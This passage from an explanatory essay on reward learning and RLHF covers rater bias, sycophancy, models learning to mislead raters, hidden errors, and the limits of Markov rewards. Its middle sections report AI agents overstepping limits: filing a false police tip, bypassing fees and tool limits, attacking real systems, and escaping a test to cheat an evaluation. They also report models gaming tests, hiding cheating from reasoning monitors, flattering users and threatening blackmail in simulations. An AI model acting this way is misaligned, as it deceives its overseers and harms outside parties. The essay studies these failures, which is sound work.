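Which reading is right matters more if developers add up scores over a whole conversation. Suppose every reply scores −1. A problem solved in two replies then totals −2 and one solved in five totals −5, so the chatbot does better by being brief. Adding 2 to every score fits the raters' choices equally well, but the totals become 2 and 5, and the chatbot now does better by prolonging the conversation. Scores that measure regret avoid this problem if the best available reply always scores zero, because extra replies then add nothing. But when Knox and colleagues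 had a program make comparisons by regret, the scores learned from them put the best option only close to zero, so an agent could still seek or avoid the end of a task for no good reason.

### Changing the question

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether researchers can influence what people rank. They used the same kind of van game and taught everyone the same scoring rules, so the participants differed only in how they were asked to judge. Some saw each clip's partial return or regret. Others practised calculating one of these numbers beforehand. For a third group, the researchers changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

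| What the researchers changed | Did choices move towards partial return? | Did choices move towards regret? |
|---|---|---|
| Showed the number beside each clip | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in the van game, then tested people in a new game | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | Yes, slightly | No significant change |

The first experiment had about 40 people per group, but the others had only nine or ten, so the researchers could easily have missed small effects in them. They suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out. There was also less room to improve the match with regret, because people with no special training already matched it more closely than people trained on partial return matched partial return.

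In another experiment, the van could enter tunnels that sent it to a random place, so a good decision could have a bad result, or vice versa. Asking about "better decision-making" again had no significant effect. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people think about where the van ended up, but it made their choices fit regret significantly better instead. So the wording of a question can change what people rank, but not always as intended.

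### What raters believe the model can do

Even a rater who judges decisions has to assume something about what the agent will do next. The regret formula assumes the agent will act as well as possible. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that people rely instead on their own beliefs about the agent's abilities. In their model, the values in the regret formula come from the policy the rater imagines the agent following, which may be far from the best policy.

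One of their examples is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Suppose arriving by the short road is worth 10, arriving by the long road is worth 6, and going over the cliff is worth −100. A rater who thinks the car never makes mistakes should prefer the clip where it takes the cliff road. If she thinks it has a 10% chance of going over, the cliff road is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, and she should prefer the long road. Her preference switches to the long road once she thinks the risk is above about 3.6%, even though her values and the clips she sees stay the same.

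Dandekar and colleagues tested this with simulated driving videos. First, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no such video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. The researchers recruited 259 people, kept 46 per group after attention checks and balancing, and analysed only the answers given with extreme confidence. Those who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video.

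Watching a crash could also make people more cautious about driving in general. To check that the videos had changed beliefs about this particular car, the researchers asked both groups which skills it still needed to learn. The group that had seen the crash wrote more critical comments about its safety, which supports the researchers' explanation but doesn't rule out the other one. The instructions may also have affected the results. They told participants that their choices would help improve a self-driving car, and the researchers worded them so that people would not simply rate the clips. People asked which drive they liked better might have paid less attention to what the car could do.

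Raters who overestimate an agent can teach it behavior it can't carry out. Dandekar and colleagues simulated an agent that had to cross a grid without falling off a cliff. When the agent moved at random half the time, it did better with a simulated rater who knew this (an average score of −7.4) than with one who assumed it made no errors (−8.5), because the second rater taught it to walk too close to the edge. But when it moved at random 10% of the time, it did better with the rater who assumed no errors (3.1) than with the one who knew the true rate (1.5).

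Something similar could happen with chatbots. A rater who thinks a model often gets medicine wrong may prefer "ask your doctor" to a specific answer, even one she knows is correct, because she doesn't want to encourage the model to give more specific medical answers. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters typical samples of the current model's behaviour before they start. The samples have to be representative, because a developer who showed only the successes would be steering the ratings.

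## What do ratings of text miss about results and conduct?

A rater who compares two answers sees only the text. She usually doesn't see what happens to someone who follows the advice, or what an agent did before it wrote its closing message. So she may like an answer that leaves people worse off, or approve of a result that an agent got by means she would reject. Following up shows whether advice worked, but it doesn't show how an agent got its result. Someone who checks that Maria has her 200 euros still won't learn about the invented death.

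### Flattery that earns good ratings

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it flatters users or agrees with them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how common this is in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they are in the wrong, using only posts where the forum had voted yes. On average, 11 AI models answered that the writer was not at fault in 51% of these cases. The researchers also showed the models statements about potentially harmful actions, such as deceiving someone. Of the replies that clearly took a side, 47% endorsed the action.

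Two experiments tested what such replies do to people. In one, 804 participants read about a quarrel and then read an AI reply that either backed the writer or sided with the forum. They answered questions as if they were the writer. In the other, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. The table shows how the sycophantic replies changed average answers on a seven-point scale:

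| | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair things | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. Training a model on their ratings would therefore teach it to flatter.

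The evidence that flattery leaves people worse off is less direct. The experiments recorded what participants intended just after reading or chatting, not whether they later apologised. When participants discussed their own quarrels, nobody independently judged who was at fault, and some of those who felt less need to apologise may have been right. The forum's votes provide an independent judgement for the imagined quarrels, although Cheng and colleagues note that such verdicts probably reflect American norms. The friend waiting for an apology may lose the most but doesn't rate the replies. Sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

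These ratings may still accurately reflect how pleasant the flattery felt. But many people would object to being flattered if they noticed it, and ratings they give before noticing can't include that objection.

### Answers that convince without being correct

Cheng and colleagues studied ratings without training a model on them. In an earlier experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models and then checked what they had learned. The models answered questions about long passages or wrote programs. People had three to ten minutes to judge each answer, and the researchers knew which answers were correct.

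After training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. People accepted incorrect answers more often than before, by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. Although nobody had asked them to deceive anyone, the models had learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the few tests a hurried person would try. If raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing one, both get the same score, and training favours whichever is easier to produce.

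The researchers also trained models directly on correctness, rewarding answers only if they matched the known solution and programs only if they passed every test. This made more answers correct, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, training did not reward good explanations, and people often replied that they were unsure, which limits the use of even a correct answer.

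### Rating an answer after seeing what it leads to

One remedy is to ask for the rating later. Suppose Leila asks a shop's chatbot whether a laptop has the port she needs, and it doesn't. If the chatbot says it does, she buys the laptop expecting it to be worth 8 to her, but it turns out to be worth 2. If the chatbot tells the truth, she buys another laptop that she expects to be worth 5, and it is. A rating at the end of the chat measures her expectations, which the chatbot can raise by lying, so the lie scores 8 and the truth scores 5. If she gives the rating after delivery, it measures what she got, so the lie scores only 2 while the truth still scores 5.

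Waiting for every delivery would make training very slow. *RLHS* (2025), by Kaiqu Liang and colleagues, therefore simulates what happens next and shows the result to the evaluator before asking for a rating. In Leila's case, a language model would simulate the purchase, and the evaluator would see her open the box and find no port. The researchers tested this method on three tasks in which a chatbot advises a customer, and in experiments with people. This method served users' interests significantly better than ordinary RLHF and kept their satisfaction high. Some of the improvement carried over to tasks that were not used in training.

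The same model can produce both the advice and the simulation. It may have correct information that the laptop has no port, which the simulation can use, whereas Leila's expectations depend on what the chatbot told her. If the model's information about the laptop is wrong, the simulation will repeat the mistake. The researchers add that a simple simulation may not be enough when a decision has complicated effects over a long time.

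Hindsight ratings would probably work less well for advice about quarrels than for advice about laptops. Leila can see that a port is missing, whatever the chatbot said. But Cheng and colleagues' participants became more convinced that they had been right, so someone who later learns that her friend has stopped calling may just blame the friend. Her rating would stay high because the flattery had changed how she judged the result.

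### When the rater sees only part of what happened

A rater can also misjudge an agent because some of its work is hidden from her. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), by Leon Lang and colleagues, analyses this problem mathematically. In one example, an agent installs software while the rater reads a log. The agent can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, the agent has installed a driver, which is worth 1. It can stop there or try to install a second program. The attempt is equally likely to succeed, which brings the total value to 4, or to fail, which damages the system and brings the total to −4. If the log shows only the driver, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, so she values the log at 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5.

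| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | 0.5 |
| Stops, and spends 0.2 on a detailed log that proves it | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Tries the second program with errors visible | 0 | 0 |
| Tries the second program with errors hidden | 0 | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.25 |

Stopping is best, but RLHF trains the agent to try the second program and hide any errors. If the agent could not hide errors, RLHF would train it to waste effort on the detailed log.

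Lang and colleagues prove that whenever RLHF goes wrong for this reason, at least one of these two things happens. For each trajectory, let G be its true value and Ĝ the value the rater infers from what she sees. Averaging over an agent's trajectories gives

average Ĝ = average G + average overestimate − average underestimate.

RLHF selects the policy with the highest average Ĝ. If that policy has a lower average G than the best policy available, the rater must overestimate it more, or underestimate it less, than they do the best policy. The researchers call the first "deceptive inflation", as with the hidden errors, and the second "overjustification", as with the detailed log. "Deceptive" describes the effect on the rater and doesn't imply that the agent intends anything.

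The proof assumes that the rater correctly values whatever she believes happened, so better values or more careful judgement wouldn't help her, though better information might. If developers know exactly what raters see and how they infer the rest, they can sometimes work out the true values from the ratings. In other cases, different values would produce the same ratings, so no analysis of the ratings can identify the true ones.

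### Grading results, steps or the whole record

Hidden errors matter because they damage the system. Maria's objection to the lie doesn't depend on any damage, so an accurate measure of the final result could still miss it. Whether training can take account of her objection depends on what developers grade:

- **Outcome supervision** scores only the end of a task. The agent gets 1 if the refund arrives and 0 if it doesn't.
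- **Step supervision**, also called process supervision, scores each step separately. A grader can mark down the email that mentions a death.
- **Trajectory supervision** scores the full record of what the agent did. A grader can also object to patterns, such as 400 polite emails to the airline in one afternoon, each of them acceptable by itself.

Researchers first compared outcome and step supervision on mathematics. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Jonathan Uesato and colleagues, 2022) found that the two methods produced about the same share of correct answers to primary-school problems. But a model can reach a correct answer by faulty reasoning, for example if two mistakes cancel out. To avoid this, the researchers needed feedback on steps, or a reward model that had learned to give similar feedback. Their best method reduced the share of correct answers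 with faulty reasoning from 14.0%, the best earlier result, to 3.4%.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Hunter Lightman and colleagues (2023) used harder problems and about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. They trained a reward model to estimate the chance that each step was correct, and multiplied these chances to score a whole solution. For example, a solution with five steps at 95% each scores 0.95⁵, or about 77%. When this model selected the best of many attempted solutions, the final answer was correct for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for a model trained only on final answers.

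### Checking steps is different from valuing them

Lightman and colleagues judged step supervision by how many correct final answers it led to. They would have had little reason to pay for 800,000 judgements of steps if grading only the answers had worked as well. This reason to care about the steps is instrumental, like Maria's preference for honesty when she fears that the airline will check.

In mathematics, a bad step makes the answer unreliable, but an agent's step can be objectionable and still very effective. *Math-Shepherd* (2023), by Peiyi Wang and colleagues, replaced human judges of steps with a program that completes the solution several times from a given step and scores the step by how often the answer is right. Applied to Maria's refund, this method would give the honest request 0.6 and the lie 0.9, since those are their chances of success. The developers would be teaching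 the agent to lie even though they were grading every step.

A person judging steps might make the same mistake if her instructions ask only whether a step helps. Her answer would also depend on how well she expects the agent to do afterwards, as in the cliff road example from Dandekar and colleagues. But to judge whether an email is honest, she only has to read it and know the facts.

More recent research uses human judgement of an agent's steps to stop it from gaming its results. In *MONA* (2025), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues studied a model that first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training rewarded it for passing its own tests, so it learned to write easy ones. The researchers instead rewarded each step by how good it looked to an overseer at the time, with no credit for making later steps easier, so the model had no reason to write easy tests. But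 an agent trained this way may miss good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognise.

### Workarounds on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four groups of cases in which Claude models used unacceptable means on real websites. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have submitted, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool.

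Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the server belonged to a university, the unpaid data came from a state agency's database, and the form was a police department's tip page, which Claude filled in with invented information. Anthropic didn't publish the number of incidents or the share of test runs in which they occurred, so we can't tell how common this behaviour is.

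The database case shows the limits of grading only results. If the task was to find a record and Claude found the right one, a grader who sees only the answer should give it full marks. The answer would be just as accurate and useful if Claude had paid, but someone who reads the full transcript can see that it didn't.

Anthropic says that the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the police marked the tip as spam but called it "unacceptable" that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident. Their objection to how Anthropic had dealt with them doesn't depend on whether the tip did any harm.

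More serious incidents had come to light in the summer, when Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the models seemed focused on completing their assigned tests rather than on goals of their own. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that one model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library and another attacked a company's website in four runs. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the tests were misconfigured.

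These models did what the tests required, but on systems where it was not allowed. Even a complete list of their commands wouldn't show whether they acted badly, because the same commands would harm nobody if used against a simulated company. A fair judgment also depends on what the models had reason to believe. Anthropic concluded in September that they had disregarded evidence that the systems were real.

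Training that rewards results may not explain all such behaviour. In earlier simulations, Claude threatened to blackmail people. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced this to internet text portraying AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. Anthropic also found that RLHF based on chats was not enough for models that act as agents. This would make sense if chat raters almost never see a model send an email or open a database, because their ratings would then contain few or no judgements about such actions.

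Developers now also test conduct directly. In simulated workplaces, Anthropic has caught agents altering records, hiding a change to a program and mislabelling a transcript. An evaluator who saw only the finished work could easily miss all three. Anthropic wants concrete examples like these so that other developers can check their own models for the same failures.

### Failing a task before breaking a rule

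Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its AI models, published in September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task. A model must fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). The 37-page draft is meant to guide the development of models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

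This puts every result within the rules above every result outside them, much like Sandbu's runner who would rather lose fairly than win by cheating. It is stricter than Maria's own ranking, which put a dishonest refund above an honest failure. An agent that follows such a code would sometimes fail to get her money when she would rather have had it.

Microsoft may want this priority for the results it brings. Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026) says that the company cited recent hacking campaigns aided by AI agents. It also quotes the code's guiding idea that "people matter more than AI". That idea could support human control even where an AI would do no harm without it.

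A strict priority needs a clear account of what counts as a rule. The state agency's fee was clearly a rule. The limits on Claude's fetching tool are harder to classify, because a limit could be a deliberate ban or a technical shortcoming that a good assistant would work around. A model that treats every obstacle as a ban will give up on many harmless tasks, but if it treats obstacles as shortcomings, it will sometimes access things it has no right to access.

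The priority can also stop a model from helping in an emergency. In Sen's example, Donna breaks into an office to save Ali from a beating, which a model bound by the code could not do. Refusing to break in is easier to defend for a model than for Donna, because people can invent emergencies to manipulate the model, and many copies of it may make the same mistake at once.

### Would better outcome measures be enough?

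One could argue that all these problems come from measuring results badly. If the score had counted the university's security, the police officers' time and the agency's lost fee, Claude would have had no reason to do what it did. Developers could then let models find their own methods. Grading results has also been very successful. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a model trained mainly by checking its final answers, whose score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The researchers had also tried scoring individual steps, but found it hard to define a step, judge whether it was correct and stop the model from exploiting the scores.

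The argument is right for some tasks. If a computer can check a proof, there is no reason to object to how a model found it, as long as the model did nothing but think. Outcome measures can also account for methods that cause visible damage, such as breaking a server.

The lie in Maria's case leaves no such trace. Suppose developers give the agent 1 point for a refund and subtract c points if the lie comes to light, which happens with probability d. Honesty earns an average of 0.6 points, and lying earns 0.9 − d·c. Honesty scores higher only if d·c is more than 0.3. If half of all lies come to light, a penalty above 0.6 is enough, but if only one in a hundred does, the penalty has to exceed 30. The agent could also reduce the expected penalty by hiding its lies better. Developers could bring d close to 1 by having someone read the emails, but that person would be grading the trajectory, even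 if the developers called the verdict an outcome measure.

Developers can redescribe the outcome to include "obtained without paying the fee", and the formula will work, but they still have to discover that the fee was unpaid and decide that it matters. The agency may have lost only a few dollars, so a measure of harm would give the case little weight, but the agency was entitled to decide who could use its database and on what terms.

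Agents can also target the measure itself. Hürriyet Daily News reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. They would have had just as much reason to target a more accurate score.

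Grading the whole record, including a model's reasoning, can teach the model to hide its intentions. Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, studied a model that cheated on programming tasks, in some cases by making a program exit before the tests had run. The model often wrote down its plan to cheat, and a second model that read this reasoning caught the cheating more often than one that saw only the actions. But when the researchers penalised the model for such reasoning during training, it eventually learned to cheat without mentioning it. They recommend against strong pressure on a model's written reasoning, even if the model performs less well without that pressure, so that people can still use the reasoning to detect cheating.

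In response to its own cases, Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that a new monitoring system reliably catches such behaviour. According to Rijo, Anthropic says the new system blocked every case the company described. Such a block works whether or not the model has learned to give weight to the rule, but only for actions the system recognises.

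## Which kinds of preference can a reward function express?

Suppose Maria's agent emails the same airline clerk every morning and afternoon, and can address him by his first name or his surname. She doesn't mind which it uses, but she wants it to use the same one in both emails, because switching would seem careless. Neither email is wrong by itself, so a grader who scores emails one at a time has no reason to mark either one down.

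Researchers study wishes like this with the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. It has five parts:

- **States:** the situations the agent can be in, such as "morning email due".
- **Actions:** what it can do in each state.
- **Transition probabilities:** how likely each next state is, given the current state and action.
- **A reward function:** a number r(s, a) for taking action a in state s.
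- **A discount factor:** a number γ between 0 and 1, by which a reward shrinks for every step it lies in the future.

The value of a policy π is the average total reward it earns from the starting state s₀:

V(π) = average of r(s₀, a₀) + γ · r(s₁, a₁) + γ² · r(s₂, a₂) + …

The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest value. "Markov" means the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

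### Two emails, four policies

Some preferences fit this model easily. If Maria always wants the surname, she can give 1 point for each email that uses it and take away 1 for each that doesn't. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that the same method works for any single policy without memory or randomness.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three richer kinds of goal that a person might specify: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. They proved that each kind includes goals that no Markov reward function can express.

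Maria's wish is one of the smallest such cases, with two acceptable policies out of four. Let w and x be the rewards for using the first name and the surname in the morning, and y and z the corresponding rewards for the afternoon. For simplicity, we leave out the discount, which would only shrink y and z.

| Policy | Acceptable to Maria? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| First name both times | Yes | w + y |
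| Surname both times | Yes | x + z |
| First name, then surname | No | w + z |
| Surname, then first name | No | x + y |

The two acceptable totals add up to w + x + y + z, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Suppose Maria chooses rewards that give both acceptable policies the highest total, say 10. The unacceptable totals must then also add up to 20, and since neither can be above 10, both are exactly 10. The agent therefore has no reason to avoid switching. Ranking trajectories doesn't help, because the same four sums apply to the four possible days.

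Abel and colleagues use the opposite wish, in which the agent must take a different action in each of two states. Swapping the names of the actions in one state turns their case into Maria's. In another of their examples, a robot on a grid may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one.

The result depends partly on what "express" means. Suppose Maria only wants the agent to use the surname at least once a day, which makes three policies acceptable. If each use of the surname earns one point, these policies total 2, 1 and 1, and the fourth totals 0, so every acceptable policy scores higher than the unacceptable one. But if she wants all three to tie for first place, the fourth must tie with them, by the same sums. Training aims for the highest total, so under the one-point rule an agent that learns well will use the surname every time, although Maria would have been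 happy with less.

To see how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, usually with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward function, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found an efficient method for constructing a suitable reward function or establishing that none exists. The designer has to know the environment, though, because a goal can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but no single one that works in both.

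A reward function also cannot express a preference about how an agent would behave in situations that never occur. Suppose the clerk is always friendly, and Maria wants an agent that would stay honest even with a hostile one. Two policies that differ only in how they would treat a hostile clerk earn the same reward, so no reward function can rank one above the other. Her wish resembles Nora's concern with how the ballots would have counted if people had voted differently. A developer could make the difference visible by testing the agent on hostile clerks, but that would change the environment.

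### Why a coin toss never comes out ahead

Suppose the agent tosses a coin each morning, then uses the first name all day on heads and the surname all day on tails. If the two fixed policies have expected rewards of 10 and 6, the toss has an expected reward of ½ · 10 + ½ · 6 = 8. If both have 10, so does the toss. Maria can therefore be indifferent between the toss and the two fixed policies, but she can't strictly prefer the toss to both. Dr Chang's wish to draw lots didn't fit expected utility for the same reason.

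Randomness can still help an agent that lacks information. A robot might have to turn left to leave one room and right to leave another, without being able to tell the rooms apart. If it always turns the same way, it will get stuck in one of them. If it tosses a coin at every step, it will eventually leave either room. The coin helps only because it produces sequences of turns that neither fixed rule would.

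Many training methods also reward randomness directly, by adding an entropy bonus of −Σ p · ln p, where p is the probability of each action. The bonus is 0 when one action is certain and 0.69 for a fair coin toss, so tossing a coin between two actions worth 10 each is worth 10.69. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, notes that this violates the independence axiom, and defends the violation by distinguishing lotteries the environment imposes on an agent from choices the agent makes itself. Independence still applies to imposed lotteries. But an agent that chooses could have done otherwise, and the bonus represents the value of that freedom, much as Kreps's diner values a longer menu. On this account, an agent should like choosing at random at least as much as having the same lottery imposed on it. The bonus matches Dr Chang's ranking but not his reason for it, which was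 that he would rather not choose.

### A thousand requests for a name

Suppose a thousand novelists each ask an assistant to suggest a name for a heroine, and it tells them all "Iris". Each novelist has received a good answer, but someone could still object to the assistant always giving the same one, for example because a thousand novels will now have a heroine called Iris.

This objection concerns the assistant's policy rather than any single reply. In the usual set-up, each request is a complete episode, so the value of the policy is

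V(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y), summing over the possible replies y,

where π(y) is the probability of reply y and r(y) is its score. If ten names are equally good and each scores 1, "always Iris" is worth 1, and so is an even spread over all ten. No other scores would make the spread strictly better than each of the ten names given every time, because its value is the average of theirs. Marking Iris down would only make some other name the favourite.

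Real models do repeat themselves. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when Llama 4 was asked 100 times for a short article on a well-known physicist, it wrote about Stephen Hawking every time. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models to name one member of each of 95 everyday categories, usually eight times each. When asked for a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time. When the prompt was just "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity". In 18 of 20 categories with comparable human data, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's.

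Rewards may not be the only cause of this. Parikh also examined three families of open models at successive stages of training. The models moved most towards the common answers when they learned from example answers, and changed little in later stages.

However, rewards can make an existing imbalance worse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) shows that under a standard form of training, the push an answer receives is its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose a model says "Iris" 50% of the time and "June" 30%, and gives an unusable reply 20% of the time. The names score 1 and the unusable replies 0, so the average is 0.8 and each name exceeds it by 0.2. Iris gets a push of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and June gets 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so Iris's lead grows even though both names earn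 the same reward. The push weakens as the unusable replies disappear, but by then Iris may dominate.

Sinha and colleagues correct this by dividing each reward by how often the model gives that answer, so Iris earns 1/0.5 = 2 and June earns 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3. In theory, training then leads the model to give the two names equally often. But the score for "Iris" now depends on how often the model says it, so it is no longer a score for that single answer alone.

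RLHF normally includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, and this penalty also depends on the whole policy. If ten names score the same, the best policy keeps them in their original proportions. The penalty can therefore preserve existing variety, but a model that began by saying "Iris" ten times as often as "June" should still do so after training. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a weak penalty often fails to preserve even those proportions in practice. To keep them, a model has to coordinate its probabilities at every word where two valid answers diverge, and concentrating on a few answers is an easier way to become reliable.

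Developers can also score several replies together, which *SPIRAL* (2026) calls set reinforcement learning. For example, the score might be the number of different names in four replies to the same request. A model that always answers "Iris" scores 1, while one that chooses evenly among ten names scores 10 × (1 − 0.9⁴), or about 3.4, on average. Each reply then gets credit based on the scores of the sets that include it. Counting differences alone would encourage nonsense, so *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) gives credit for variety only to replies that are above a quality threshold and differ enough from the most similar reply in the group.

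Another approach is to have the model put several answers into one reply, so that an ordinary score for replies can reflect variety. In the medical test in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), models trained this way suggested more distinct diagnoses, which suits a doctor who wants to consider several possibilities. It doesn't fully answer the objection about the novelists, because all thousand of them could receive the same list of ten names.

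### When a reward function is enough

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected sum of some reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions a person's preferences must meet for this to be true. The preferences are over lotteries whose outcomes are histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions. Four of the conditions are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity), and the fifth is temporal γ-indifference.

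Let A and B be two possible futures, and let t be a step that comes before either of them. The fifth condition requires a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)].

An earlier step may shrink or even erase the difference between two futures, but may never reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward function, with a discount that can vary from step to step, can represent a person's preferences exactly when those preferences satisfy all five conditions.

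Maria's wish about the emails breaks the fifth condition. She wants the afternoon email to use the same name as the morning email, so u(first name) must be greater than u(surname) if the morning email used the first name, and smaller if it used the surname.

Other preferences violate independence, the condition that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one is preferred. Suppose Maria wants as many refunds as possible, provided that her agent lies in no more than 10% of cases. With method A, the agent never lies and recovers 60% of refunds, while with method B it lies in 20% of cases and recovers 90%. She prefers A because B exceeds the limit. Now suppose the agent uses A or B for half of her claims and a third method, which involves no lying, for the rest. Using B for that half leads to lies in only 10% of all cases and recovers more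 refunds than using A, so she now prefers B. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with limits of this kind can also violate continuity.

Bowling and colleagues rule out the wish for an agent that would stay honest with a hostile clerk at an earlier step, by assuming that people judge policies only by the histories those policies produce. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) call this assumption one natural choice among several, and say that researchers have yet to explore the alternatives fully.

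The axioms also exclude people who can't compare two goals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that accepting the reward hypothesis rules out incomparable goals from the start. Independence and completeness have long been proposed as standards of rationality. The fifth condition has a weaker claim to be one, since it isn't irrational to want an afternoon email to match the morning's.

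### Other ways to state a goal

If an ordinary reward function can't express a wish, a designer can state the goal differently. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of doing so. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they determined whether the first could express every ranking of policies that the second could. These are four of the alternatives to ordinary reward:

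| Way of stating the goal | What determines a policy's rank | A wish it can express |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | Rewards that also depend on a small memory | Use the same form of address in both emails |
| Linear temporal logic | The chance that a statement about the whole trajectory is true | Get there eventually, no matter when |
| Regularised reward | Rewards, adjusted for how the agent spreads its choices | Spread the replies evenly over ten names |
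| Outer nonlinear reward | Any function of the average total reward | Recommend an independent hotel at least half the time |

In the last case, the person doesn't care whether the share of independent hotels is 50% or 90%. If each reply gets an ordinary score, the policy's value changes linearly with that share, so it can't jump at 50% and then stay level.

Each of these four methods can express some ranking that the other three can't. Temporal logic, for instance, only marks each trajectory true or false, so it can't put three policies in strict order when the policies and the environment are deterministic. The most expressive methods let a designer rank policies however she likes, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise such rankings in general. Such a ranking may not have a best policy. If someone wants "Iris" as often as possible but not every time, 99.9% is better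 than 99%, and any share below 100% can be improved on in the same way.

Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a single Markov reward function can't express most goals that combine several objectives, most attitudes to risk, or most "modal" goals, which depend on what an agent could do as well as what it does. A robot that must always keep a way back to its starting point has a modal goal. Suzumura and Xu's diner, who values steak more if he could have ordered fish, also has one in a sense.

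Several reward functions together can express more than a single one can. Suppose the first gives 1 point for using the first name in the morning and subtracts 1 for using it in the afternoon, and the second does the opposite. If Maria requires both totals to be at least zero, the two consistent policies pass and the two inconsistent ones fail. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) gives the exact conditions under which reward functions can pick out a set of acceptable policies, and shows that several together can always do so if the policies involve no randomness. However, an agent that tosses a coin to choose the name for each email also passes Maria's test, because both its totals average zero, even though it switches names on half of all days.

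### Adding history to the state

The most direct way to make Maria's wish expressible as a reward is to give the agent a memory. If the afternoon state records which name the agent used in the morning, there are three states instead of two: morning, afternoon after using the first name, and afternoon after using the surname. A reward of 1 for matching the morning's choice now depends only on the current state and action, and it ranks the policies as she wants. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that should bring coffee only if someone has asked for it and not yet received it. The robot needs to remember only whether a request is outstanding.

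If the state records everything that has happened, a reward function can represent any preferences that satisfy the first four axioms. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for each step as the change in utility it brings, r = u(history with the step) − u(history without it). The fifth condition is no longer needed because the state contains enough detail, as is also the case when outcomes can be redescribed without limit. A reward function still can't represent preferences that violate independence, such as a strict preference for a coin toss, unless the state also records that a coin decided.

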